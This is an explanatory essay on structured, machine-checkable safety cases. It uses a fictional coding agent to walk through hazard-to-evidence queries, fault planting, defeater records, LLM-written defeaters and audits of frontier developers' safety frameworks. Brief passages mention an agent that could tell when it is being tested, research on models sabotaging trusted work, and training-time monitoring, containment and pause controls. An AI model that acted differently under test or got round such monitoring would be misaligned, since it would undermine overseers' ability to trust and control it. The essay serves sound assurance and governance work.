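Zhao's example of aggregation is a pair of image classifiers that vote. One scores 0.8 for robustness to attack and the other 0.6, and the "conservative" rule gives the pair the lower score, 0.6. But the pair can do worse. If the first classifies 80 of 100 attacked images correctly and the second 60, they might both be right on only 40. Exactly one is right on each of the other 60, and if the vote always picks the wrong answer there, the pair scores 0.4. The company could make the same mistake if it assumed that two safeguards together are at least as good as the weaker one.

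The dependency rules also need care. In Zhao's example, a chatbot can count as truthful only if its documents are accurate and it retrieves the right ones. The release check treats these conditions as sufficient, but a chatbot can retrieve the right document and still misquote it.

The case study follows a chatbot that answers questions from a collection of documents. The collection has 8,000 documents with a factual accuracy of 0.95, and the company adds 2,000 with an accuracy of 0.80. A propagation rule takes the weighted average:

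(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92

This figure is right for the whole collection, but 0.80 would be a better guide if most users ask about topics in the new documents. The pipeline then checks that training finished properly, and any later performance result can be accepted only if it did.

After release, a monitoring program checks a sample of 1,000 answers and finds that the error rate has risen from 2% to 5%. This is above the company's 3% limit, so the program alerts an engineer. Because the rate is also above 4%, the program automatically restores the previous version of the chatbot.

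With 1,000 answers, an observed rate of 5% is compatible with a true rate between about 3.6% and 6.4%. The alert was therefore well founded, but the case for restoring the old version was slightly weaker. Zhao suggests storing confidence intervals so that the policy can take this uncertainty into account. A bigger problem is that the old version might do no better, because the likely cause was users asking about topics that the documents covered poorly.

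Zhao presents the case study as a proof of concept. It shows how a safety case could respond to new evidence within minutes, but it doesn't compare the framework with other ways of managing releases. For judgements that are hard to measure, Zhao proposes a signed expert statement, which the release policy can require alongside the test results. The company could use one for A1. But none of the six fields identifies a hazard, so the framework can't show when a hazard has no assertions.

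### Systems that already join hazards to arguments

The published system closest to the proposal is for medical devices. In Europe, manufacturers must convince a certification body that they have controlled a device's risks, and they usually do so in long text documents. *A Farewell to Harms* (Gorczyca, Arndt and colleagues, 2024) presents Riskman, which applies an OWL reasoner and then a SHACL validator to the manufacturer's risk records.

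One example is an insulin pump that vibrates to warn the patient of a problem. The hazard is that the vibration alarm fails. The patient may then overlook the problem, receive too little insulin and lose consciousness. The manufacturer argues that the pump has other ways to alert the patient. Three smaller arguments support this: the pump also shows a visual signal, repeats that signal, and sounds an alarm if the patient doesn't respond.

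Riskman records each risk twice, as an "analysed risk" and then as a "controlled risk" with an argument attached. Its constraints include the following:

- Every controlled risk has exactly one top-level argument.
- Every branch of the argument ends in a record of how the manufacturer implemented the measure.
- The remaining risk is no more probable or severe than the original one.

None of the seven constraints in the paper requires an analysed risk to have a corresponding controlled risk. A manufacturer could analyse the failed alarm, do nothing more about it, and still satisfy all seven. The same kind of gap allows a hazard to have no claim, and a user could close it with one more constraint.

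Gorczyca and colleagues do not try to judge whether a measure is good enough, for example, whether 0.5 mm of insulation prevents electric shocks. They expect the main benefit to be speed, because manufacturers could fix incomplete files before submitting them and avoid a first round of review that can take months.

*Supporting Cybersecurity Risk Management for Medical Devices via the SECUMAN Ontology* (Diller, Esslinger et al., 2026) extends the approach to security. Each top-level argument includes a test report, and each lowest-level argument states its assumptions. In the paper's example, a password policy protects patient data, assuming that nobody leaves the password on a note stuck to the device. The evidence for the policy is a configuration showing that encryption is enabled, which is a different safeguard. The example is only an illustration, but a check that only confirms evidence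 is present would miss this mismatch.

Other systems make looser connections. Wei and colleagues built a tool that links a safety case to hazard analyses and design models, and identifies the parts of the case that a change may affect. They tried it on an underwater robot. In one example, Foster and colleagues attach a whole hazard log to a claim as context. That link would stay intact if someone added a new hazard to the log, so it wouldn't show that the new hazard had no claim. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues list several earlier systems that connected ontologies to safety cases, but found these systems either obsolete or not publicly available.

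### Four links for the coding agent

None of these systems connects individual hazards to evidence about a particular version of an AI model. The company can do so by adding four links to the records it already has:

- from each hazard to the claim that it is controlled
- from each claim to the safeguard it relies on
- from each claim to its evidence
- from each piece of evidence to the version of the agent that produced it.

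For H1 and human confirmation, the file would include these lines:

```turtle
ex:H1               ex:isAddressedBy   ex:G2 .
ex:G2               gsn:supportedBy    ex:G6 .
ex:G6               ex:reliesOn        ex:humanConfirmation .
ex:G6               gsn:supportedBy    ex:Sn3 .
ex:Sn3              gsn:refersTo       ex:confirmationLog .
ex:confirmationLog  ex:producedWith    ex:agentVersion20 .
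```

The properties marked "gsn:" are from OntoGSN. The link from claim to evidence takes two steps because a GSN solution (here Sn3) only points to the evidence. The company, its records and the properties marked "ex:" are fictional. The combination of four links is an illustration, not a published standard.

The hazard record, written in AIRO's terms, already lists human confirmation as a safeguard against H1. A program can compare the safeguards in this record with those cited in the argument. If an engineer cited refusal training in support of G2, the program would find that the record doesn't list it as a safeguard against H1. This mismatch, which can be found only by comparing the two files, means that either the record is incomplete or the engineer cited the wrong safeguard.

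The company's evidence records look like this:

| Evidence | Supports | Date | Agent version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission settings | G4 | 1 December 2026 | blank |
| Deletion test | G5 | 13 November 2026 | 2.1 |
| Confirmation log | G6 | 20 October 2026 | 2.0 |
| Refusal test | G7 | 12 May 2026 | 2.0 |

A colleague has also added H3, leaked passwords, to the hazard list. The company has withdrawn assumption A1 after finding that reviewers confirmed half of all commands within two seconds.

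### Five queries and their answers

On 4 December 2026, with version 2.1 in use, an engineer runs five queries in SPARQL, the standard query language for such files. Unlike an OWL reasoner, a SPARQL query can treat the file as complete and return records that lack a certain link.

| Query | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which hazards have no claim? | H3 |
| Which lowest-level claims have no evidence? | G8 |
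| Which evidence is more than 180 days old? | Refusal test |
| Which evidence has no link to version 2.1? | Permission settings, confirmation log, refusal test |
| Which claims rest on a withdrawn assumption? | G6 directly; G2 and G1 through it |

For H3, someone has to write a claim about leaked passwords and support it. For G8, the company needs evidence, such as the agent's network settings, that the agent can't send malware to other computers. The query covers only the lowest-level claims because G1, G2 and G3 get their support from other claims, so including them would produce false alarms.

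The refusal test is 206 days old, which is past the 180-day limit. That limit is a convention, and a change of version is usually a better reason to repeat a test than its age. The confirmation log is only 45 days old, but it came from version 2.0, and the new version may not ask for confirmation as reliably.

The permission settings appear in the fourth answer because their version field is blank. This is a false alarm, since the settings belong to the server and not to the model. The record should have a separate field for the server's configuration. If the engineer had asked for evidence from a version other than 2.1, the query would have skipped every record with a blank version field, including a real test whose version somebody had forgotten to enter.

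For the withdrawn assumption, the query starts at G6 and follows the "supported by" links up to G2 and G1. Both may still be true, because the permissions and the agent's own behaviour might control H1 well enough, but somebody has to decide whether they do. The company could also make reviewers wait ten seconds before confirming a command, measure how many bad commands they catch, and replace the assumption with that evidence.

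The deletion test appears in none of the answers because it is recent, ran on the right version, and is linked to a claim. But the engineers ran it only on Linux and on only 30 different tasks, and none of the five queries checks whether that is enough to support "rarely" in G5.

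## Which faults does automatic checking find, and which does it miss?

Suppose the company has fixed every problem its five queries found. H3 (leaked passwords) now has a claim, every test has run on version 2.1 of the agent, and the company has replaced its assumption that reviewers read every command with a measurement of how many bad commands they catch. The queries now return nothing. A tester then plants four faults in the file, one at a time, and runs the queries, the SHACL validator and the OWL reasoner after each one.

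| Fault | What the tester does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing link | Deletes the link from G7 (the model refuses requests for malware) to the refusal test | Found by the query for claims without evidence |
| Contradiction | Records that the agent can write to the billing folder, which is on the production server | Found by the reasoner, because G4 rules this out |
| Irrelevant evidence | Replaces the refusal test with one whose prompts ask for hate speech | Missed |
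| False premise | Adds assumption A2 to G4, that the agent acts only through its own account, although it can read a file containing an administrator's password | Missed |

The reasoner catches the contradiction only because the company wrote G4 twice, once as a sentence for people and once as a formal statement that the agent cannot write to anything on the production server. Goals in an ordinary GSN diagram are only text, and if G4 were too, the reasoner would accept the new record.

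The hate speech test passes the automatic check because its record has a recent date, the right version, a refusal rate of 97% and a link to G7. The company could add a field for the hazard that each test covers and require it to match the claim. That would catch an honest mix-up, but it would miss the error if an engineer entered H2 without reading the prompts.

A2 is even harder to detect because the permission settings in the file match the live settings, so a script that compares the two finds nothing wrong. The settings limit only the agent's own account, but the agent can use the password to log in as somebody else. The company has a hazard record for leaked passwords, but nobody has connected it to G4.

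### Fallacies in real safety cases

Irrelevant evidence is common in practice. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006), two of the four researchers separately reviewed three industrial safety cases. These covered letting aircraft fly closer together vertically over Europe, storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay, and managing European airspace as a whole. The "found by both" column is calculated from their tallies.

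| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Agreed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical separation | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Waste store | 3 (one later rejected) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

In the vertical separation case, 16 of the 29 fallacies were reasons that did not support the claim they were attached to. One claim was that there was enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crew training was valid. Only one of its four premises was relevant. The other three were that various parts of the training had been specified, which doesn't show that the training is good. The reviewers worked from a GSN diagram that properly linked every premise to its claim, so a link checker would have passed the argument.

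The reviewers themselves were unreliable. They eventually agreed on 45 fallacies, but only 8 of these had been found by both reviewers. That figure somewhat overstates their disagreement, because reviewer A stopped marking one repeated fallacy after the first few instances. But in the same safety case, each reviewer also found two uses of ambiguous or misleading language, with no overlap.

The resulting taxonomy has 33 fallacies in eight groups. It leaves out fallacies of formal logic, because engineers can write purely deductive arguments formally and let a machine verify them. Most of the remaining fallacies are therefore ones a machine can't easily check. "Unrepresentative sample" would apply to a deletion test that ran only on Linux. "Fallacious composition" means inferring that a whole is safe because its parts are. The whole-airspace argument did this when it treated each region separately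 and left out handovers of aircraft between controllers.

Software can help with a few of the 33. Circular reasoning sometimes shows up as a loop of links, but an argument can also be circular because it restates its conclusion in different words.

### The case against relying on structure

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is the best-known critic of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she defines a safety case narrowly, as an argument for why a system is safe. She worries mainly about confirmation bias, because people whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is.

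Automatic checking could make this worse. The company's query returns claims that lack support, so an engineer who sees G7 on the list will search for a refusal test with a good result. Once they attach one, G7 disappears from the list. None of the five queries returns claims that nobody has tried to refute.

Leveson (2014) prefers that regulators prescribe a process. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a thread on a system safety mailing list, she argued that following a required process isn't subject to confirmation bias, because the developer doesn't choose which information to give the regulator. She also doubted that the US government would pay for enough regulators who could evaluate any argument a company might submit. She was replying to Les Chambers, an engineer who had written a safety case for an underground railway. He had argued that developers have to present evidence to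 a regulator under any system, and that "beautiful paperwork" about a test often has no bearing on how good the test was. Both have a point, since a prescribed refusal test would have stopped the company from substituting the hate speech test, but it would not have revealed the administrator's password unless somebody had thought to prescribe a search for passwords.

Leveson's claim that safety cases are associated with worse results is weaker. Her 2011 paper stated that some industries using them, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson found no source for this and wrote that published North Sea data did not support it. He was not neutral, having helped to develop Britain's offshore safety case rules, but he accepted her point about confirmation bias. He proposed countering it with rigorous challenge by a competent regulator,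 which he thought she had neglected. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins also consider confirmation bias a credible criticism, but reject some others as based on false premises.

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official 2009 review into the 2006 loss of a Nimrod aircraft, as calling its safety case "riddled with errors" and "essentially a 'paperwork' exercise" that "missed the key dangers". Critics often cite the same safety case as one that was complete on paper, which isn't quite what the review found. Software might have caught some of the errors, depending on what they were, but it could not have supplied the missing dangers. Nimrod is therefore poor evidence about what happens when a structurally perfect safety case is wrong, and better evidence that having a safety case can reassure people who should not be reassured. Leveson's 2011 testimony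 to a US Senate committee, *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*, describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees write elaborate safety arguments and do little to make the system safe.

### How Assurance 2.0 responds

Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) keeps the structured argument but assesses separately whether the conclusion follows and whether the evidence is good enough. It also requires a thorough search for defeaters and aims to record each one in the safety case, along with how the developer dealt with it.

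On the first question, every step of reasoning should be deductive, so that the lower claims guarantee the upper one. The step from "the agent's account cannot write to the production server" to "the agent cannot write to the production server" is not deductive without a side claim that the agent has no other way to write to the server, which is roughly what A2 states. An engineer following the method would have to write A2 down before anyone knew it was false, and a reviewer could then question that specific claim.

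The evidence must cross a threshold of credibility, which a "confirmation measure" can help to assess. A simple one compares how likely the evidence E is if the claim C is true with how likely it is if C is false:

P(E | C) / P(E | not C)

Suppose a safety case claims that a model reliably refuses requests for malware, and a good score on a malware refusal test has a probability of 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. The ratio is 9, so the result is strong evidence. A good score on a hate speech test might have a probability of 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.8 if it is false, because many models that help with malware still refuse to write hate speech. The ratio is then about 1.1, so the result is very weak evidence. A program can calculate these ratios, but somebody has to read the test prompts to estimate the 0.8.

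Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence in Assurance Cases with CLARISSA*, argue that confidence can't be reduced to a single measurement. They look at the argument and its evidence, the defeaters, and the doubts that remain. According to *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), somebody has to accept those doubts explicitly before the safety case is complete.

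*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of defeaters, rebutting and undercutting. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false, such as a log showing that the agent changed a record on the production server yesterday. An undercutting defeater gives a reason to doubt the claim but does not show that it is false. For example, "The test prompts were not about malware" undercuts G7, but the model might still refuse malware requests.

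Some engineers measure confidence by counting defeaters. If the company has recorded ten and resolved eight, it writes 8|10. This score is simple to compute, but the company could easily inflate it to 48|50 by recording and resolving forty trivial defeaters, which wouldn't make the agent any safer. *Assurance 2.0* ties confidence to the severity of defeaters as well as their number, but software would have to rely on the severity that someone entered.

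Recording doubts separately also helps to show how a single factor can undermine several branches of an argument. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025) point out in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* that a tree diagram doesn't show this. For example, if the agent can tell when it is being tested, the deletion test and the refusal test both become less convincing, and so do the claims about H1 and H2. One defeater record linked to both tests would make the shared weakness visible.

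This is a reasonable answer to Leveson, since engineers now have to look for reasons the system might be unsafe. But usually the same engineers at the same company do the searching, and they decide when they have searched thoroughly enough.

### Does formalization help reviewers?

In a 2015 survey of proposals to formalize these arguments, Graydon, a NASA researcher, argued that nobody had shown that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. Formal logic could even do harm by limiting the audience to people who can read it, which might exclude the security engineer who knows about the password.

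An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would plant faults in several safety cases, give some reviewers the prose and others a formal version with its checking tools, and count the faults each group found and the false alarms it raised.

The nearest studies don't test whether a formal notation helps reviewers find faults in a safety case. Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled trials to measure whether the taxonomy of fallacies made students and professional engineers more accurate at marking fallacious arguments. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) describes an experiment on whether the notation influences the structure of the argument, which concerns writing safety cases rather than finding faults in them. The proofs about the Tokeneer door system did expose conditions missing from its specification, but no second group of reviewers tested whether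 careful reading would have found the same gaps.

Evidence on safety cases in general is also limited. Wilkinson agreed with Leveson that few rigorous studies had examined whether they work. He cited a 2003 literature review that found good support for the view that Britain's offshore rules improved how companies identified and controlled hazards, in some instances because the companies had never thought about their operations so systematically before. That benefit comes from writing a safety case, and a company might get most of it without formal logic.

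### Defeater Cards

A recorded doubt is useful only if the next reviewer can understand it. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, found that several defeaters in the literature amount to little more than "Unless it doesn't work". From 46 papers and their own experience, they derived 16 criteria for documenting a defeater and turned them into a one-page form, published in June 2026. A shortened card for the administrator's password might look like this:

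| Part of the card | Entry |
|---|---|
| Metadata | D1, version 1, 4 December 2026, status: open |
| What? | Affects G4. The agent may be able to log in through another account. Source: outside tester |
| Why? | The permission settings limit only the agent's own account. Severity: high |
| Who? | A security engineer; no automated tools |
| When? | Whenever the agent reads a file that contains a password |
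| Where? | Production server; tasks in the shared code folder |
| How? | Remove passwords from files and scan weekly for new ones. Limitation: the scan recognises only common formats. Remaining risk: passwords in chat messages |

The status and affected claim are the most useful fields for software, because a query can use them to list every claim with an open defeater. The company's five queries could not do this. The "how" part is more useful to a human reviewer, because it requires the company to admit what its fix doesn't cover.

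A filled-in card can still contain faults, as one of the paper's two worked examples shows. It concerns a drone's system for detecting and avoiding other aircraft. The paper's text links the defeater to claim G1.2, but the card lists claim C3.2. A link checker would flag this if the safety case had no C3.2. According to the card, delays of more than 1.5 seconds also violated a 2-second limit. A 1.6-second delay would satisfy that limit unless it is added to the normal reaction time, and the card doesn't specify whether it is. The proposed fix keeps the camera from pointing towards the sun, but the card also lists radar clutter as a cause of the problem. Only someone who reads the card for its meaning would catch these last two faults.

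Gohar and colleagues also warn of "defeater hacking", where a company leaves out serious doubts or fills its list with minor ones to make the safety case look robust. They suggest third-party assessment and automated searches of logs and past failures as possible remedies. They have released twelve more cards from seven systems but left user studies to future work, so we don't yet know whether the cards help reviewers find more faults.

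### Doubts written by language models

If a company's engineers are biased towards their own argument, the company could ask a language model to attack it. Gohar and Lutz (2024) made the first measurements of this approach in *CoDefeater*. They gave GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, one claim at a time and asked it for every defeater it could find, with no information about the system and no examples. The claims came from two safety cases for which people had already written defeaters: 61 claims with 103 defeaters for the machine that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own beams, and six claims with 20 defeaters for a drone's battery.

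In both safety cases, GPT-3.5 fully matched more than half of the known defeaters, partly matched more than a third, and missed fewer than 15%. Two people judged the matches and largely agreed, with a kappa of 0.81. For the drone, GPT-3.5 also produced five plausible defeaters that the experts had overlooked, including interference from attacking birds, which are a real danger to drones.

The study gives no false alarm rate. Gohar and Lutz mention that some answers were redundant or far-fetched, such as defeaters about budget constraints, but they don't count them. Without a false alarm rate, the hit rate is hard to interpret, because a model can match more known defeaters just by listing more. At 20 defeaters per claim, engineers would have 1,220 to read for the collider's 61 claims.

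The 17 defeaters that GPT-3.5 missed matter more for the coding agent. The model had difficulty identifying doubts about unstated assumptions. One claim was that the collider's protection system would trigger a beam dump only if it lost a certain 10 MHz signal. The human analysts asked whether that was the right signal to monitor, since a similar one might be mistaken for it. GPT-3.5 produced no defeater about the choice of signal. A2 would be the same kind of fault if nobody had written it down.

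*Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) cites a 2025 objection by Graydon that such work redefines defeaters as hazards or failure conditions, which are different from flaws in logic. The attacking birds, for example, are a good addition to a hazard list, but they don't show that any step in the argument was faulty.

The closest thing to a false alarm rate comes from the data that Rohlinger and colleagues analyse. In 2024 Viger and colleagues had GPT-4 generate 172 defeaters, for a car's adaptive cruise control and for the same collider system. Two reviewers rated three parts of each defeater (what the flaw is, where it is and why it matters) as missing or non-compliant, generic, or specific and reasonable. These are the results for "why":

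| | Cruise control | Collider |
|---|---|---|
| Defeaters | 75 | 97 |
| Specific and reasonable, according to reviewer 1 | 55 (73%) | 65 (67%) |
| Specific and reasonable, according to reviewer 2 | 50 (67%) | 69 (71%) |
| Same rating from both | 42 (56%) | 61 (63%) |
| Kappa | −0.02 | 0.15 |

By this standard, between a quarter and a third of the defeaters had a weak reason. This share differs from a false alarm rate because a vague doubt can point to a real problem and a specific one can be wrong. The reviewers agreed on roughly how many reasons were weak but often disagreed about which ones. For cruise control, they agreed no more often than chance. Agreement was better on the other two parts, with kappas from 0.17 to 0.44, but still too low for a company to rely on one reviewer to filter out bad doubts.

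Rohlinger and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier to do the rating, though it isn't ready to replace a person. They report an average F1 score of 0.84, but it scored only 0.43 to 0.69 against each reviewer separately. The test set consisted mostly of defeaters on which the reviewers disagreed, and the 0.84 probably counts a match with either reviewer, which is easy to achieve when one has chosen "generic" and the other "specific". For cruise control, the classifier rated the reason as specific and reasonable for 40 of 42 defeaters.

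Language models can also review a whole safety case. *LLMs as Judges* compares four models from 2024 and 2025 and ranks DeepSeek-R1 first, ahead of GPT-4.1. The scores measure how coherent, useful and informative the reviews were, not what share of known faults the models found. The models sometimes invented problems or gave advice too generic to use, and the study concludes that human reviewers are still needed.

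All of these models are old by now, and current ones would probably miss fewer faults. The results also depend on which files a model can open. A model given only the coding agent's safety case can't tell that the refusal test is about hate speech, while one that can read the test file would probably detect this at once. With access to the shared folders, a model could look for the administrator's password instead of only suggesting that there might be one. To find out how far to trust the model, the company could plant faults like these in some copies of the safety case, leave other copies alone, and count both the faults it finds and its false alarms.

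## Could an outsider audit today's frontier-model safety documents this way?

The company with the coding agent can open its own test logs and permission settings. An auditor outside OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic has to begin with what the developer publishes. Five questions show how far a published document would support the checks described so far:

1. Can a reader find individual hazards in it?
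2. Can a reader tell which safeguards address each hazard?
3. Can a reader trace each piece of evidence to a test and a model version?
4. Can a reader see what objections people raised, and the replies?
5. Can a program read any of it?

*A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* has a longer checklist that applies to one published claim at a time, so it would be more useful once an auditor has found the claims. Its nine points include the threshold, the remaining risk and the decision that depends on the claim.

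OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets Californian and European rules on frontier models. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines on safety cases for training cover what the company should establish before a frontier training run continues. Google DeepMind released the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. Anthropic published a pilot report in October 2025 on the risk of its models sabotaging work they are trusted with, and made risk reports a regular part of its safety policy in February 2026.

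| Document | Hazards | Safeguards for each | Traceable evidence | Objections | Machine-readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | Four broad risks, three of them with capability tiers | No, one general description | Kinds of evidence, no results | Partly: an internal justification lists what would undermine it | No |
| OpenAI's training guidelines | Misaligned behaviour during training | By layer: training, containment, monitoring | Inside the company only | Yes: a written dissent and a reply | No format given |
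| Google DeepMind's framework | Capability levels in several areas | For security, yes; otherwise in general terms | A plan, so no results | No | No |
| Anthropic's pilot report | Yes, as routes to sabotage | Partly | Partly, with redactions | Yes, in separate reviews | No |

Only the last of these contains an argument about particular models. The other three set out how a company will reach its decisions, so it would be unfair to fault them for having no test results. But an auditor who wants a complete argument has to assemble it from several documents.

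For H2, help with malware, OpenAI's framework has a category for cyber offence with three tiers. At tier 1, a model gives about as much help as public sources do, or assists with known methods of attack. At tier 3, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The framework describes safeguards, such as automated classifiers, monitoring and human review, for all risks together. Refusal rates for malware are in a separate document, the system card for the product Codex. The category, safeguards and refusal rates share no identifiers, so the auditor has to connect them by reading.

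The framework doesn't cover H1. It addresses severe harm, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and losing a month of billing records usually falls far short of that. OpenAI does address destructive actions in the safety document for GPT-5.3-Codex, so the company knows about the hazard, but an auditor who searched only the framework would miss that discussion.

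### An early template

One earlier document did connect hazards to evidence. In November 2024, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues) set out for the UK's AI Security Institute how a developer could argue that a model isn't capable enough to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. The argument starts from risk models, which describe who might use the AI to attack what. From each risk model, the developer derives simpler test tasks, decides how to run them, and connects them to the results.

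For H2, the risk model might be an employee with little technical skill who asks the agent for ransomware. A matching test task could be writing a program that encrypts the files on an unprotected test machine. If the agent fails at this even with good tools and many attempts, it would presumably also fail against a real company's defences. The argument depends on the test being easier than the real attack, so an auditor should examine that claim first.

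Feakins and colleagues object that one claim in the template, that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", rests directly on evidence with no argument in between. Goal Structuring Notation allows such a link, and the coding agent's safety case has several, so a link checker would pass it. The objection is still good, because nobody has explained why the tests support so strong a claim. No set of tests could establish "no risk" anyway, since even 600 episodes without a failure were consistent with a failure rate of 0.5%.

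The template has since become less useful to leading developers for a different reason. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, notes that models have now found and exploited previously unknown software flaws. The developer of such a model can no longer argue that the model lacks this ability, so it has to argue that its safeguards work. Unlike an argument from inability, that argument must link hazards to safeguards.

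### Objections and vetoes at OpenAI

OpenAI's September guidelines are the most detailed of these documents on how to challenge a safety case. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever scores well.) 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure:

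1. The training team writes the safety case, covering alignment training, containment and monitoring.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk.
3. The training team replies.
4. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.

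A dissent report is close to a collection of defeaters, and the required reply makes the report harder to ignore. If the company stored each objection as a record with an author, a reply and a status, a query could list every objection still open when the leaders approved the run. Vetoes would need records too, because an outsider who saw only the runs that went ahead could not tell whether anyone had ever vetoed one.

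OpenAI's board has a similar power, and the public learned from a court case how often the board had used it. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's restructuring, the chair of the board's safety committee testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had twice formally requested that models be delayed. This is evidence that internal objections can have consequences. An auditor should find such requests, and the reasons for them, in the safety documents.

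Other parts of the guidelines would suit automatic checking well. The company should keep unalterable records of everything its agents do in training, testing and internal use. Each high-priority alert has a deadline, and if nobody acknowledges the alert by then, the training run pauses automatically. A program with access to the logs could compare each missed deadline with the time of the pause. If the company finds a new problem that might invalidate the safety case, such as a security flaw, this should trigger a plan to pause all affected runs.

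These are still guidelines. 卜 reports that OpenAI was introducing them internally and expected to revise them within weeks. In November the company followed them with *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its practice that groups safeguards by stage: research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI can reportedly stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, a detail that the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 put in the headline of *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). This claim is precise enough to audit. An auditor would want the trial logs, including how many jobs were running and whether 35 seconds was the average or the slowest time.

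### Starting from capabilities or from hazards

Safety engineers define a system and its setting, list the hazards, and then estimate the risk from each. Feakins and colleagues argue that work on frontier safety cases concentrates on what a model can do. Google DeepMind, for example, defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists capability thresholds among the features that twelve developers' policies share.

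The starting point matters for the coding agent. Deleting the wrong folder (H1) takes no special ability, and a weaker model may well do it more often than a strong one, so no capability threshold would bring H1 into the safety case. A threshold is useful for H2, because a model that can't write working malware does little damage by agreeing to try.

Feakins and colleagues make a similar point about goal misspecification, where developers train a model towards a goal other than the one they intended. They ask whether such a mismatch becomes a hazardous event only once it could cause billions of dollars in damage, and who would decide.

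Feakins and colleagues also object that most frontier safety cases cover only the decision to deploy. A developer tests a finished model, finds nothing wrong and concludes that it is safe to release. Aerospace engineers argue from the design decisions they made throughout development, and testing is one step among many. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this objection, since they apply during training. But Feakins and colleagues also oppose separate safety cases for separate stages, because the stages affect one another. If OpenAI used the same hazard identifiers in its case for a training run and its later case for releasing the model, a program could at least list the hazards that appeared in the first but not in the second.

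Developers have good reasons for starting with capabilities. They can test what a general-purpose model is able to do before release, when they don't yet know who will use it or for what. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, points out that safety engineers first draw a boundary around the system and specify its operating conditions. They also usually concentrate on harm from intended use. Operating conditions are hard to specify for a model that anyone can use for anything, and much of what frontier developers fear is deliberate misuse.

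A capability test can also deal with many hazards at once, because a model that can't do something can't do it for any user. But better tools or instructions may later bring out an ability that the test missed, so OpenAI treats a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do. It has also treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that they had. For harmful manipulation, such as interfering in elections, OpenAI largely gives up on capability tests before release and expects monitoring afterwards to work better.

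Feakins and colleagues' worked example suggests that the two approaches are hard to separate. One of their two hazardous events is "CBRN capabilities", the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under the definition they adopt, a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm, and a capability isn't an event. "A user obtains a working recipe for a nerve agent" would be a hazardous event. If an ontology declared capabilities and events disjoint, a reasoner would report a contradiction once someone entered the item as both.

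An ontology could combine the approaches by using capabilities to decide which hazards apply. The earlier example rule attached H1 to any AI system with write access to company data. Another rule could attach a set of hazards to any model that reaches tier 2 for cyber offence, and each hazard would then need a claim, safeguards and evidence. The developer could keep its thresholds, and an auditor would get a list of individual hazards. Hazards like H1, which need no threshold, would be on the list from the start.

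### What developers have to publish

Two sets of rules already require developers to publish some safety information. One is California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, which requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part. They may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

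The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign it send their safety framework and a report on each model to the EU AI Office. They publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so the public version may leave out much of what the Office can read.

OpenAI uses its framework to meet both sets of rules, and its four risk categories are the same four that the Code specifies. The law has therefore produced something like a shared taxonomy, though a very coarse one, and neither set of rules calls for a machine-readable format. According to the Carnegie report, California still has to decide how detailed these frameworks should be, so the state could ask developers to list individual hazards and link them to safeguards without needing a new theory of AI risk.

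Singer and colleagues call the approach behind SB 53 "trust but verify", meaning that companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check it. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier*, by Martin and Kelly (2026), likewise argues for constraints on development that outsiders can verify and audit. So far, the disclosure is further along than the checking. Singer and colleagues say California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a proposed federal framework, objects that the framework's most important requirements rely on test methods and certified assessors that do not exist yet.

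### Access and independence

Some evidence should stay confidential. The full results of a refusal test, for instance, would show attackers which requests for malware the model answers. An auditor therefore has to see evidence that the public can't, which means the public has to trust the auditor.

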